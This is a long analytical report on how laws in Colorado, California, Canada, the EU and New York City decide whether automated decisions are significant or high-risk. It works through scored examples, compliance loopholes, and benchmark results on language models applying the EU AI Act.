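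But the subject of a decision settles only part of each test. In Colorado, the software would also have to determine whether a price is likely to keep someone from getting insurance, whether a scheduling change is routine, and whether federal health privacy law covers the deployer. It can look up whether the privacy law applies, but the other two questions require much the same evidence as "similarly significant". A list of fields also doesn't help determine how large a part the machine played in a decision.

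A list also makes a classifier look more accurate than it is at finding serious effects. Suppose an online marketplace makes 10,000 automated decisions about customers and sellers each month. Of these, 2,000 concern credit, and 300 of the 2,000 are serious. The other 1,700 are mostly instalment plans for cheap goods. Of the 8,000 decisions that don't concern credit, 50 are serious, such as closing the accounts of people who live off their sales.

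A program that flags every decision about credit would apply this part of California's list without a mistake. It would catch 300 of the 350 serious decisions, or 86%. But only 15% of the decisions it flagged would be serious, and it would miss every seller who lost an income. Better software would not change these figures, because the errors come from the list.

The marketplace could use the list as a minimum and also look for serious effects in decisions the list doesn't cover. For instance, it might flag any decision that permanently closes an account with regular sales. The law would still require it to treat the 1,700 minor credit decisions as significant, whatever their effect.

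Deployers can also design their systems to avoid the lists. A Colorado bank that refuses a loan because of a score must explain the refusal. But it could instead show its cheapest loan only to people with high scores and advertise an expensive one to everyone else. People with low scores would never apply for the cheap loan, so the bank would have no refusal to explain. The bank could call this a "differentiated product recommendation", which the law excludes even though lending is on the list. Applicants would see only the offer they received, but the bank could use its logs to identify who never saw the cheaper one.

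The same problem arises with job advertisements. In another of the OAIC's fictional cases, a job site shows an engineering vacancy mainly to men because most of the employer's engineers are men, and a female graduate never sees it. The regulator asked whether this is a decision. It may be one under Australia's principles, because failing to make a decision counts as making one, and official notes on the law mention advertising that limits access to jobs. Colorado's law excludes advertising, so a classifier that followed it exactly would label the site's choice as minor, even though the law would cover an employer's refusal to hire the same graduate.

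## Canada's questionnaire: turning seriousness into a score

Canada's federal government grades decisions on four levels, while the European, American and Australian tests classify them only as significant or not. A department that wants software to make or support decisions completes a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, and the points for its answers determine the level. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, which sets management rules for federal departments, maintains the questionnaire and the directive that makes it mandatory. The directive took effect in April 2019 and applies to systems that departments developed or bought after April 2020, according to the Secretariat's wiki page *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision Making*.

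A yes-or-no test still comes before the score. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* limits the directive to decisions that could affect someone's "legal rights, privileges or interests", but includes systems that only support such decisions. For example, Veterans Affairs Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* (2026) concerns a tool that summarizes medical and service records for disability claims. Article 22 of the GDPR would probably not apply to this tool, because employees decide every claim.

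### From answers to a level

The current version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, dated 28 May 2026, has 65 questions about risk in six areas.

| Area | Examples of what the questions cover | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | Reasons for automating, the groups served, the risk of fraud | 10 | 22 |
| System | Who built it and who is accountable for it | 9 | 17 |
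| Algorithm | Whether staff can explain its outputs, whether it keeps learning | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | The field, such as social assistance or immigration | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | Effects on people and the environment, how long they last, whether they are reversible | 20 | 52 |
| Data | Personal information, number of sources, bias | 16 | 55 |

Riskier answers earn more points, up to a total of 169. Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, cover what the department does to reduce the risks, such as consulting people, keeping records of decisions and offering a way to challenge them. If the department earns at least 80% of these mitigation points (62 or more), its risk score falls by 15%. The final score, as a percentage of 169, determines the level.

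The levels determine what the department must do. The table uses the 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which the government amended in June 2025.

| Level | Score | Typical effects | Who may decide | Expert review | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Little or no impact, reversible and brief | Software alone | None | None |
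| II | 26–50% | Moderate, likely reversible and short-term | Software alone | At least one expert | None |
| III | 51–75% | High, difficult to reverse and ongoing | A person makes the final decision | At least one expert | The department's top official |
| IV | 76–100% | Very high, irreversible and perpetual | A person makes the final decision | At least two experts | The Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

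From Level II, the department must also tell people in plain language that it uses an automated system. Staff training requirements become stricter with each level. At Level I, the department only has to publish a general explanation of common results, but at higher levels it must give an individual explanation when it refuses someone a benefit or service.

The third column describes effects on people's rights, health and economic interests and on ecosystems, and the questionnaire covers each of these. In the spring 2025 wording, which the Secretariat published in *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025), departments rate each effect on a four-step scale from "little to no impact" to "very high impact". One similar scale runs from "reversible" to "irreversible", and another runs from brief effects to perpetual ones.

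The points for these answers are added to the points for everything else, so a system's level can differ greatly from the description of its effects. Two extreme cases show how little the effects on people can count, though no real system is this lopsided. A system with every available point for the decision and its impact, and none in the other areas, would have 60 points, or 36%. That is Level II, so the software could make irreversible decisions with very high impact on its own. A system with no points for impact and the maximum everywhere else would have 117 points, or 69%, and would need a person to make the final decision.

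### A heating benefit near the cut-off

Suppose a federal department pays a winter heating benefit to low-income households and wants software to approve or refuse applications. The points in this example are invented but stay within the official maximums.

| Area | The department's main answers | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Project | The benefit serves disadvantaged groups, and earlier refusals led to lawsuits | 11 |
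| System | An outside company built and configured the software | 7 |
| Algorithm | The model learned from past applications and is hard to explain | 5 |
| Decision | Social assistance and economic interests | 2 |
| Impact | Full automation, reversible effects that can last for months, moderate economic impact | 30 |
| Data | Personal information and scanned letters, all from the department's own files | 28 |

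The tool scores 83 points, or 49.1%, which puts it at Level II, so it can refuse applicants without an official's involvement. The department has 61 mitigation points, one fewer than it needs to reduce the score.

Suppose a caseworker points out that the benefit covers most of some families' heating bills, and the department raises the economic impact rating from "moderate" to "high". If each step on the scale adds one point, the score rises to 84, or 49.7%, and the tool stays at Level II.

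The department might instead leave that answer alone and let the software check incomes against tax records. The software would then use data from more than one source, which added four points in an assessment that another department published under an earlier version of the questionnaire. With 87 points, or 51.5%, the tool moves to Level III, where an official has to make the final decision. It is reasonable to count extra sources as a risk, because someone may match records to the wrong person. But the tax records could also prevent wrongful refusals, and they don't make a refusal any worse for the household.

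Because of the new data, the department completes a privacy impact assessment, which earns the project its 62nd mitigation point. The 15% reduction brings the score to 73.95, or 43.8%. This returns the software to Level II, where it is again allowed to refuse people on its own. The same reduction would move any project with 87 to 99 risk points from Level III to Level II.

The answer "reversible" is also debatable. If the department wrongly refuses a family in December and corrects the mistake in April, it can pay all the money it owes, but the family has already spent the winter in a cold flat. The answer depends on whether the department considers only the money or also the months the family spent in the cold.

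### An assessment three points below Level II

Employment Insurance is Canada's unemployment benefit. When new information about a claim arrives, officials may have to recalculate what the person should have received. There are about 300,000 recalculations a year, and the number rose to more than 1.7 million during the pandemic. Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* describes a model that predicts whether a recalculation would raise the benefit, lower it or leave it unchanged. The department wanted to close the cases where the model predicted no change and have officials concentrate on the rest.

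The tool scored 30 points, which put it at Level I. That was about 24% of the 126-point maximum in an earlier scoring table from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat. Under that table, three more points would have taken the tool to Level II. Of the 30 points, 18 came from questions about data. The department answered "little to no impact" to all five questions about effects on people and the environment, and each answer added one point.

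The answer about economic interests is the hardest to accept. The department wrote that the model identifies claims with no change at a rate of 90%, and that in the worst case it would miss someone who was due a higher benefit. If 90% of the cases it closes need no change, 10,000 of every 100,000 closed cases would leave a wrong benefit in place, some too high and some too low. Officials check a random selection, and they recalculate a claim if the person asks. But people who don't know they were underpaid have little reason to ask. The department could reasonably defend its answer if most errors were a few dollars, but it gave no amounts.

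Its other explanations are no better. It gave the same paragraph about reducing the backlog as the reason for its answers on reversibility and duration, on rights, and on equality and dignity. To explain why the environmental impact was low, it wrote that officials would have more time for important cases. It answered that the algorithm was not difficult to explain, but also that the system could not produce reasons for its recommendations. It received four risk points for saying that the tool interfaces with other IT systems, and one mitigation point for saying that the tool had no connections to any.

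Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA)* gave Level II to a prototype AI assistant for a backlog of unresolved pay cases, one level higher than the Employment Insurance backlog tool received on the same version of the form. The two tools do different work, so this doesn't show that either level is wrong. But the Employment Insurance tool was only three points below the cut-off, so one or two different answers would have put both at the same level.

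### What departments have published

Departments publish their results on the Open Government Portal. The Public Health Agency of Canada released an assessment there in October 2021 for the recognition of vaccination certificates in ArriveCAN, a digital platform for travellers. In December 2022, Veterans Affairs Canada released one for a mental health benefit, and the immigration department released one for tools that help process privately sponsored refugee applications. The portal also has one from November 2025 for a tool that helps the immigration department process study permit extensions.

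The portal's search results show each assessment's subject, department and dates, but not its level, so readers have to open the assessments one by one to see how they are spread across the four levels. It would also be difficult to tell whether similar systems get similar scores, because the assessments cover such different kinds of work.

### Departments that grade themselves

A department whose score is just above a cut-off could easily adjust its answers to get a lower level. The Government of Canada's online form, the *Algorithmic Impact Assessment*, displays the score and level, and users may complete it as often as they like. It is open source, so a team can look up how many points each answer is worth. A team with 87 points can reach Level II without lying by choosing "moderate" instead of "high" for three effects that could be either.

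Repeating the questionnaire can also help a team improve its system. A team whose project scores at Level III might decide to collect less data or have officials make more of the decisions. But the published score looks the same whether the team improved the system or only changed its answers.

When a department doesn't know the answer to a question, it must choose the option with the lowest score, which makes low scores more likely even when nobody is trying to get one. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because a department gets no credit for a safeguard it can't confirm, but it has the opposite effect for risk questions, where a department that doesn't know how long the harm will last must answer that it will be brief. The Secretariat kept this rule in the May 2026 version. Choosing the highest score when a risk is unknown would be safer. Some of the newer questions, such as whether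 the training data are biased, at least let departments answer "unsure" and explain why.

The Secretariat tries to address the problem of self-reporting in several ways. Departments should complete the assessment with a team from different fields. They complete it at the start of the design phase and again before the system goes into use, and they must be ready to supply evidence. The Secretariat has also written a guide to make answers more consistent. Its checklist for reviewers, the *Liste de vérification de l'examen*, includes checking whether errors in the answers point to a different impact level.

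Review by outside experts is a good check, but the directive requires it only from Level II. A department that wrongly scores its project at Level I therefore avoids the review most likely to find the mistake. Publishing the assessments helps, because outsiders can find contradictions like those in the Employment Insurance assessment. A company's private conclusion that its system falls outside the EU AI Act's high-risk rules would usually get less scrutiny.

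The government has also revised the process. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* listed the timing of publication among the problems, and the 2023 directive requires departments to publish the final results before they start using a system. The questionnaire has grown from 51 risk questions to 65. The Secretariat's spring 2025 version includes a question about how badly people could be affected if the system wrongly included or overlooked them, which is the danger in the Employment Insurance case. That version no longer has the question "Are stakes of the decisions very high?", to which the department had answered no. Removing it is probably an improvement, because departments had to know the conclusion already to answer it.

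The revisions have not solved the problem of adding up unlike harms. The impact area's share of the maximum score fell from 33% to 31%. Adding scores lets several moderate risks together justify more care than any of them would alone, but a low score for data shouldn't compensate for an irreversible effect on someone's health. The Secretariat could keep the total but assign at least Level III to any project with a "very high" or "irreversible" effect. Departments would then have a stronger reason to avoid those two answers, and reviewers would know which answers to check first.

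### What a language model could fill in

A language model could answer many of the questions from a system's contract, design documents and privacy assessment, which would normally show who built the software, whether it keeps learning, how many data sources it uses and whether its logs record the version behind each decision. Most of these questions are in the system, algorithm, decision and data areas, which account for 95 of the 169 points, or 56%. The model could also quote the passage behind each answer, which would make a reviewer's work much easier. But it would need test results to judge whether the training data are biased or represent the people the system serves.

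It could also compare the answers with each other. The Employment Insurance form itself contains contradictory answers about whether the tool connects to other systems, as well as copied explanations.

The questions about impact are harder because the documents describe how the department expects the system to work. They may state that an official makes the final decision, but finding out how often officials disagree with the software requires watching them work or having records of their decisions. A model could find the right of appeal in the law and conclude that refusals are reversible, but it would need the department's case records to know whether an appeal over a heating benefit normally succeeds before the winter ends. Someone would also have to ask families what they do in the meantime.

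## The EU AI Act: a list of high-risk uses with exits

Canadian departments assess their own systems and publish the results. The EU's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, also relies on self-assessment, but the company that develops or sells the system, which the Act calls the provider, usually does the assessment. An employer that buys recruitment software is the deployer and may never learn why the provider classified the software as it did.

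Article 22 of the GDPR applies to individual decisions, whereas the AI Act classifies systems as high-risk or not. High-risk systems are legal, but their providers must manage risks, check data quality, keep technical documentation and make human oversight possible.

### What the provider sells the system for

Article 6 defines two kinds of high-risk system. Article 6(1) covers AI in products that already need outside safety checks, such as some machinery. Article 6(2) covers uses listed in Annex III, in areas including employment, education, credit, law enforcement and migration. Annex III resembles California's and Colorado's lists but names particular uses within each area. Under employment, for example, it lists software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates.

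The Act covers only software that infers how to produce its output. A program that applies a human-written rule to reject every applicant without a driving licence would probably fall outside it. Article 22 of the GDPR could still apply to the rejection, because the applicant is still denied the job.

Whether a system falls under Annex III depends on its intended purpose, which is the use the provider has in mind, as described in its instructions, sales materials, public statements and technical documentation. These documents exist before the system makes its first decision, and a language model can read them. A stakes classifier therefore has much better access to the evidence than it would under a test of "similarly significant" effects. But the provider writes the documents and has a financial reason to avoid a high-risk label.

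The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, explain how to interpret the intended purpose. The Commission took comments until 23 July and planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year, according to *Draft high risk guidelines* (2026) in the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded. The final version will not bind courts, but the law firm Addleshaw Goddard expects national authorities to follow the Commission's approach, according to its summary, *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high risk AI systems*.

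### Four exits, and profiling

Under Article 6(3), a system with a listed use is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, "including by not materially influencing the outcome" of a decision. Colorado uses almost the same phrase to bring systems into its law. In the EU, a provider can use this exit only if the system does one of the following:

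- performs a narrow procedural task
- improves the result of work that a person has already completed
- detects patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the completed human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
- prepares for an assessment that somebody else will make

The law firm Freshfields gives two examples of narrow procedural tasks: turning unstructured data into structured data and sorting documents into predefined categories. Software that corrects the grammar of a finished interview report would probably qualify under the second condition. The third might cover a program that flags when a manager has rated this year's staff much more harshly than last year's. Translating applications before a recruiter reads them could plausibly fall under the fourth.

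McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight*, another law firm's summary, explains that any one of the four conditions is enough and that the draft recognizes no others. But a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk, even if it meets one of the conditions. ITPro's *European Commission opens public consultation on long-awaited draft for high-risk AI guidelines* reports that Patrick Sullivan of A-LIGN, which sells compliance services, expects most providers to go wrong at Article 6(3).

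Having a person make the final decision does not take a system out of the high-risk category. According to the Commission's draft, quoted in Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026), human involvement "has no effect on the classification". Angene (2026) likewise concludes in *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* that a tool that materially influences an employment decision may be high-risk even if a manager decides. Having an employee click "approve" on every output, a way to evade Article 22, would therefore not change the system's status under the AI Act. Human involvement matters only as evidence, for example if it helps to show that the software only prepares files.

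### What a provider must record

A provider that relies on an exit must document its assessment before putting the system on the market, and authorities can ask to see the assessment. The provider must also register the system in an EU database. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law of 8 July 2026, keeps both duties but requires the provider to register less information. Its recitals still describe registration as "crucial" for supervision and public accountability.

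These duties, including registration, apply only if the provider accepts that its system has a listed use. A company that sells software for monitoring employees could therefore avoid attention more effectively by calling it a meeting planner than by claiming an exit. The database would not record that choice, so researchers who used it to count wrongly classified systems would miss such companies.

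The amending law also postponed the rules. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the law took effect on 27 July, six days before the duties for Annex III systems were due to apply. Those duties now apply from 2 December 2027, and the duties for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. As of December 2026, authorities cannot yet enforce the Annex III duties, so developers of a stakes classifier can learn only from the draft's examples and lawyers' opinions, not from enforcement decisions.

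### One recruitment tool with two purposes

Suppose an employer with vacancies for a driver, an accountant and a warehouse worker receives 400 applications and uses software that can read CVs.

The first version of the software copies each applicant's qualifications and previous jobs into a table, removes duplicate applications and puts each file in the folder for the right vacancy. Recruiters read every file. The tool is used in recruitment, so its provider should consider Annex III, but copying and filing are narrow procedural tasks. They may also count as preparation for the recruiters' assessment. The software doesn't profile anyone, because it only records what applicants have written and draws no conclusions about them. The provider can probably classify it as not high-risk.

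In the second version, the software compares each applicant's CV with those of past employees and ranks applicants by how well it predicts they would do the job. Recruiters read the top 40 files. Predicting performance is an evaluation, so the procedural exit is implausible. The exits for improving completed work and checking earlier decisions do not apply, because nobody has assessed these applicants yet.

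The provider would most likely argue that the ranking only prepares for the recruiters' decision. That argument is weak, since the ranking determines which 360 files nobody reads. Even if an authority accepted it, the system would still be high-risk, because predicting a person's performance at work from personal data is profiling.

The file sorter could also keep people from getting a job. Suppose it cannot read the scanned certificates in 30 applications and moves them to a folder called "incomplete", which nobody opens until the employer has filled the vacancies. These 30 applicants have lost their chance, just like those at the bottom of the ranking. But the software's task is still procedural, and the provider may have told recruiters to check the folder. The employer's logs could show that nobody checked it in time, which would not appear in the provider's documents because they describe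 only what should happen.

A small change to the sorter could make it high-risk. Suppose it also puts applicants with more than a year between jobs in a "needs clarification" folder, because such applicants often prove unsuitable. The Dutch data protection authority regards applying a general assumption to an individual as profiling. If EU courts read the AI Act in the same way, this folder would rule out all four exits. A monitor would need to know why the rule exists, because a folder for applicants who left the dates blank could look almost identical.

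### Renaming the purpose

The provider of the ranking software could try to make it look like the file sorter by having it produce three folders, A, B and C, instead of a list, and describing this as "sorting documents into predefined categories". Recruiters would open folder A first and might never reach C. A stakes classifier that searched the manual for words such as "rank" and "score" would not find any.

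The European Commission anticipates some of this in its draft, which requires a provider to describe any limits on use consistently in all its materials. If the website promises to "find your best candidates first", a manual that calls the software a filing tool would not help the provider much. A language model could compare the website with the manual and point out the contradiction. This check would be less effective if the provider removed the promise from the website and had its sales staff make it in person.

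An authority would be harder to fool if it tested the software. It could submit 100 pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's experience. If the software repeatedly put the less experienced applicant in folder C, it would be evaluating people, regardless of how it was described in the manual. The authority would need access to the software, but not to the employer's records.

A provider could also sell the part of a product that extracts data separately from the part that scores it. According to Freshfields, the draft leaves a component outside the high-risk category only if it is genuinely separable, does strictly procedural or preparatory work, and doesn't contribute to the high-risk purpose. An extraction tool designed to feed the scoring tool would probably fail that test, but one that an employer also used to archive invoices would be harder to judge.

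Providers might also manipulate the measurement of risk, which *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) calls "risk hacking". The Act defines risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm, but doesn't specify whether the probability is for one use of the system or a year of use.

For example, suppose a recruitment tool has a 0.5% chance of wrongly discarding any given application, and its errors are independent. Among 400 applications, the chance of at least one such error is about 87%, and an employer that received 20,000 applications a year would wrongly discard about 100 of them. A provider could truthfully report the 0.5% and leave out the other two figures. It could also collect very little data on errors, find none and estimate the probability of harm as zero. Gasiola and colleagues suggest requiring estimates under several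 definitions, which would at least make such choices visible.

Providers' room for risk hacking depends on how authorities interpret the exits. Gasiola and colleagues treat the four conditions as signs that a system poses no significant risk and think that a low probability of harm could also matter. Under the Commission's stricter reading, a system must perform one of the four tasks to qualify for an exit, however low the probability of harm. If that reading prevails, providers will gain more from redescribing the task than from adjusting their estimates of that probability.

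### When users choose the purpose

A recruitment tool has a recognizable purpose, but a general-purpose chatbot can translate a menu in one conversation and rank job applicants in the next. Its provider doesn't know what each user will ask.

Under the European Commission's draft, a system's intended purpose includes high-risk uses if the provider's materials present the system as suitable for almost anything and don't consistently exclude those uses, especially when they are feasible and foreseeable. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples or advertising promote them.

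This makes it harder for a provider to earn money from hiring departments while officially forbidding them to use the product. But it blurs the Act's distinction between intended use and "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which the Act defines as use outside the intended purpose. When a recruiter asks a chatbot to rank applicants, the request is an intended use if the provider said nothing about recruitment and a misuse if the provider clearly and consistently excluded it, although the applicants face the same risk either way.

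Classifying the whole product is also imprecise. Suppose a chatbot handles a million requests a month and 2,000 of them involve listed uses, such as ranking applicants or assessing borrowers. Classifying the chatbot as high-risk would cover the other 998,000 requests too, while not doing so would leave out all 2,000. A monitor could identify many of the listed uses, but the Act doesn't classify a system request by request. The provider could still block the requests the monitor identifies, which would make an exclusion of those uses in its terms more convincing.

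Under the Act, a company that deploys a general-purpose system and changes its purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. This would probably apply to an employer that built a chatbot into its annual staff review. It is less clear whether it applies to a single request, like that of the manager who asks an email assistant which two employees to let go. The company may not have decided to change the assistant's purpose, and may not know about the request.

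### How practitioners classify their own systems

In 2022, when the Act was still a draft, Hupont and colleagues found facial-processing systems that did not fit neatly into a single risk category. Hanif and colleagues later turned a draft of the Act into a decision tree to test whether people without legal training could classify systems correctly.

Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2025), in *Self-Service or Not?*, built an online questionnaire based on the final text of the Act. It led users through the definitions, prohibited practices, high-risk uses, exits and profiling rule. Seventy-eight employees of one large industrial company tried it on AI systems. Researchers watched 11 of them work through real projects, and the other 67 used the tool on their own.

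The observed participants had trouble with basic terms, including "AI system" and "safety component". They answered more confidently when the system had a clear purpose than when it was unfinished or had many functions. The questions about prohibited practices concerned the system's intended use, but several participants misread them because they imagined how somebody might misuse it. Imagining misuse was a sensible way to think about harm, but it led to wrong classifications.

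Ten of the 11 later answered a questionnaire, and half of those ten felt confident using the tool without help. Of the 67 who worked alone, 21 reported difficulty with particular questions, and nine of these named the one about whether other EU product laws applied and required an outside safety assessment. Users opened definitions and examples most often. Only about 9% looked up an expert's contact details, although participants rated having an expert as very helpful.

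The study doesn't report how often participants reached the right answer, so it can't show whether the confident ones were correct. It also has little evidence about decisions that affect people. The 11 observed projects included heating controls, a procurement assistant and software that detects fights on trains, but nothing for hiring or lending. A recruiter would rarely need to know about product safety law, but would have to judge whether a ranking "prepares" for a decision. Few of these participants had reason to consider that question.

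Schnitzer and colleagues also noticed that people who are unsure may choose an answer and continue. A tool that let them mark an answer as doubtful, and sent those cases to a lawyer, would use the lawyer's time better than a contact button that few people press.

### How language models classify invented systems

Language models have produced measurable results, partly because their tests were easier to mark. In *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark*, Davvetas, Papademas and colleagues (2026) tested a system that looked up relevant passages of the Act before classifying a scenario. The system's high-risk labels were correct 82% of the time (a precision of 0.82), and it found 88% of the high-risk scenarios (a recall of 0.88).

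The benchmark contains 339 scenarios, of which 86, about a quarter, are high-risk. If the rates held across all 339, the system would find about 76 of the 86, miss 10 and wrongly flag about 17 others. At a company where 5% of systems were high-risk, only about two in five flags would be correct.

How the researchers made the scenarios probably matters more than the base rate. They read the Act, drew flowcharts of its rules and wrote a separate prompt for each risk level. Each prompt told a language model, gpt-oss-120b, to invent scenarios that fit that level, so the label came before the scenario.

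This saved the researchers from having lawyers label hundreds of cases, but it probably left out the most difficult ones. A model prompted to describe a high-risk hiring system is likely to describe one that openly evaluates applicants. A provider might instead call the system a "document organizer" and mention the ranking only in a sales presentation. A better test would describe the same system twice, once plainly and once in the provider's favour, and check whether the classification changed.

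### When the answer key is too certain

In *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?*, Virgolin, Haszprunar and Regenold (2026) tested eight AI assistants on 110 questions about the Act as it stood before the July amendment. The consultancy regenold, which employs all three, ran and funded the competition. Five of the assistants were specialized products or research systems, and three were general models with search tools. In the simpler version of the test, each assistant met every marking criterion on between about 63% and 90% of the questions. GPT-5.5, a general model with basic document search, reached 89%, almost as high as the best specialized assistant.

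The two questions the assistants failed most often concern the exits in Article 6(3). The first was whether a system that structures or removes duplicate information for a use listed in Annex III is high-risk. The answer key required a clear "no", and 45 of 48 judgments by the marker, another language model, were fails. The second was about systems that detect patterns or deviations in decisions, and 43 of 48 judgments were fails. Assistants typically answered "not necessarily".

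That answer is better than the key's. A system that removes duplicates is high-risk if it also profiles applicants. A system that detects deviations does not qualify for the exit if it influences a completed assessment without proper human review. In the harder version of the test, the conversation shown to assistants before each question even included a reminder that profiling rules out the exits. Virgolin and colleagues acknowledge that these failures may partly reflect the key writer's preference.

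If developers train a stakes classifier on an answer key with this mistake, the classifier would learn that the word "deduplicate" means "not high-risk". A provider could exploit this by mentioning deduplication in a ranking tool's description. The key would also give a lower score to an assistant that gives better advice by answering "not necessarily" and then asking whether the system profiles people.

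Assistants also had trouble with a question about a change of purpose. A company wanted to use a high-risk system for something new that its lawyers considered harmless, and asked whether it still had to keep logs. According to the answer key, it did not, but 39 of 48 judgments failed. At least one assistant answered that the company had to keep six months of logs, apparently because the system had been high-risk for its original use.

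### Exceptions inside exceptions

The rule for Annex III systems has an exception with its own exception. A listed use makes a system high-risk unless an exit applies, but profiling cancels the exit. In logical form:

High-risk = listed use AND (no exit OR profiling)

The file sorter is not high-risk, because its listed use qualifies for an exit and it does no profiling. The ranking tool is high-risk because it profiles people, even if the provider is right that it performs a preparatory task. A person or model that checks only whether a tool is used in recruitment will wrongly flag the sorter, and one that stops checking once the task seems preparatory will miss the ranking tool.

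Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026) tested language models on longer chains of this kind in *Confidently Wrong*. One invented law required spacecraft crew to have 500 flight hours and a pilot's licence. People aged 60 or over were exempt, unless the mission was orbital. Anyone with at least 1,000 flight hours was exempt regardless of age or mission. A 59-year-old with 1,000 hours and no licence therefore qualified. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected this person in all three attempts, while GPT-5.4 answered correctly each time.

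Simpson and colleagues suggest that models focus on the main requirement a person fails and give too little weight to separate ways of qualifying. In a chain of exceptions, a model must also keep track of which condition cancels which, and it can understand every condition but still combine them wrongly. Prompting Opus 4.6 to check exemptions more carefully made its results worse. On the 68 spacecraft cases, it wrongly rejected four eligible people instead of seven, but wrongly accepted 20 others.

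All three researchers work for Aethis, which develops a rival method and is piloting it in British immigration cases. In this method, a language model translates the legal text into formal rules once, and a logic program then applies them to each case. The program answered all 225 cases in the main benchmark correctly, but the answer key came from the same formal rules that it executed, so the score shows consistency rather than legal accuracy. Its advantage on 949 cases from LegalBench, which other researchers made, is better evidence, although part of its lead over GPT-5.4 came from the format of the prompts.

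Between March and April 2026, Opus 4.6 went from 61 to 67 correct answers out of 68 on the spacecraft cases, with no announced version change. The newer Opus 4.7 got all 68 right. These gains weaken the case for a separate logic program, but support the company's point that a deployer cannot test a model once and assume it will behave the same way next month.

The AI Act's chain is shorter than the spacecraft law's, and current models can probably apply it once somebody has established the facts. The tests supplied those facts in clearly defined fields, such as age and number of flight hours. A provider's documents don't reliably state whether a system "performs profiling" or "materially influences the decision". A logic program would need the same two facts, and if the provider supplied them, the program would apply the rule perfectly to the provider's claims, whether or not they were true.

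None of these three tests measures how well language models apply Article 22 of the GDPR. A benchmark for it could reuse decided cases such as the Ola and Uber rulings, if they were labeled in the more detailed way described earlier. Its answer key would have to accept "not proven" as well as "yes" and "no".

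## New York City's hiring law: when employers decide whether they are covered

Coverage under New York City's Local Law 144 depends on how much weight an employer gives the software's output, so an employer can avoid the law without changing the software or its manual. If two companies use the same ranking tool, the law may protect applicants at only one of them. By contrast, a provider that wants to avoid the EU AI Act's high-risk rules has to redescribe its software.

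The city adopted the law in 2021 and has enforced it since 5 July 2023. Employers may not use an "automated employment decision tool" for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. They must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it.

The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes, races and ethnic groups. The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), which contains the detailed rules, gives an example in which a tool selects 48% of men and 47% of women. Dividing the women's rate by the men's gives the impact ratio, here 0.979. A low ratio doesn't require the employer to stop using the tool, although discrimination laws still apply.

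The law covers hiring and promotion in general, so nobody has to judge how serious a particular decision is. Employers must still judge how much the automated tool contributed to it.

### A score that counts most

The law applies to tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. Under the department's rules, a tool does this only if the employer uses its score, ranking or other simplified output in one of three ways:

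- as the only factor
- as one of several criteria, with more weight than any other
- to overrule a conclusion based on other factors, including a person's judgment

A score that counts as much as the interview substantially assists the decision in the ordinary sense of the phrase, but not under the rules, because the employer doesn't give it more weight than the interview. Employers apply this test to themselves, and *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) points out that the law offers no formal way to challenge their answer.

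### 391 employers and 18 audits

For that study, 155 Cornell University students acted as job seekers in October and November 2023. They searched 391 employers' websites and LinkedIn and Indeed profiles for audits and notices, spending up to 30 minutes on each. Wright and colleagues chose the employers at random from a list made up mainly of companies that had hired Cornell graduates, so the sample leans towards professional jobs.

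The researchers counted 18 audits and 13 notices after checking the students' findings and writing to the employers. Of the 267 employers with openings in New York at the time, 14 had published an audit and 12 a notice.

Some documents were hard to find. Fleischer-Black's *NYC AI Audit Law* reported that a trade publication had found only five companies' audit results by mid-September 2023, although Wright and colleagues had already found 14 employers' audits a month after enforcement began. But Wright and colleagues list seven possible reasons for a missing document, and only one is that the students overlooked it. The right-hand column applies the city's rules to each reason.

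| Possible reason | Has the employer broken the law? |
|---|---|
| It uses no such tool | No |
| It uses one but doesn't know about the law | Yes, if the law covers the tool |
| It has decided that the law doesn't cover its tool | Only if it is wrong |
| It is still looking or waiting for an auditor | Yes, if it already uses a covered tool |
| It has an audit but keeps the results private | Yes, if the law covers the tool |
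| It sends notices by email or post | No, but it must still publish the audit summary |
| It has put the documents somewhere obscure | Probably, because the audit summary must be clear and conspicuous |

Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance," meaning that outsiders can count the employers that comply but not those that break the law. The students found 14 audits among the 267 employers. If only those 14 employers used covered tools, all of them had published their audits, but if 140 did, nine out of ten were breaking the law.

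The employers' answers don't show whether the law covers them. Of the 26 that replied to the researchers, 23 wrote that the law did not apply to them, and many of them may well be right. One company had stopped using such tools for New York jobs, so the law had worked even though the company published no audit. Another published an audit with a long disclaimer that its tool wasn't covered.

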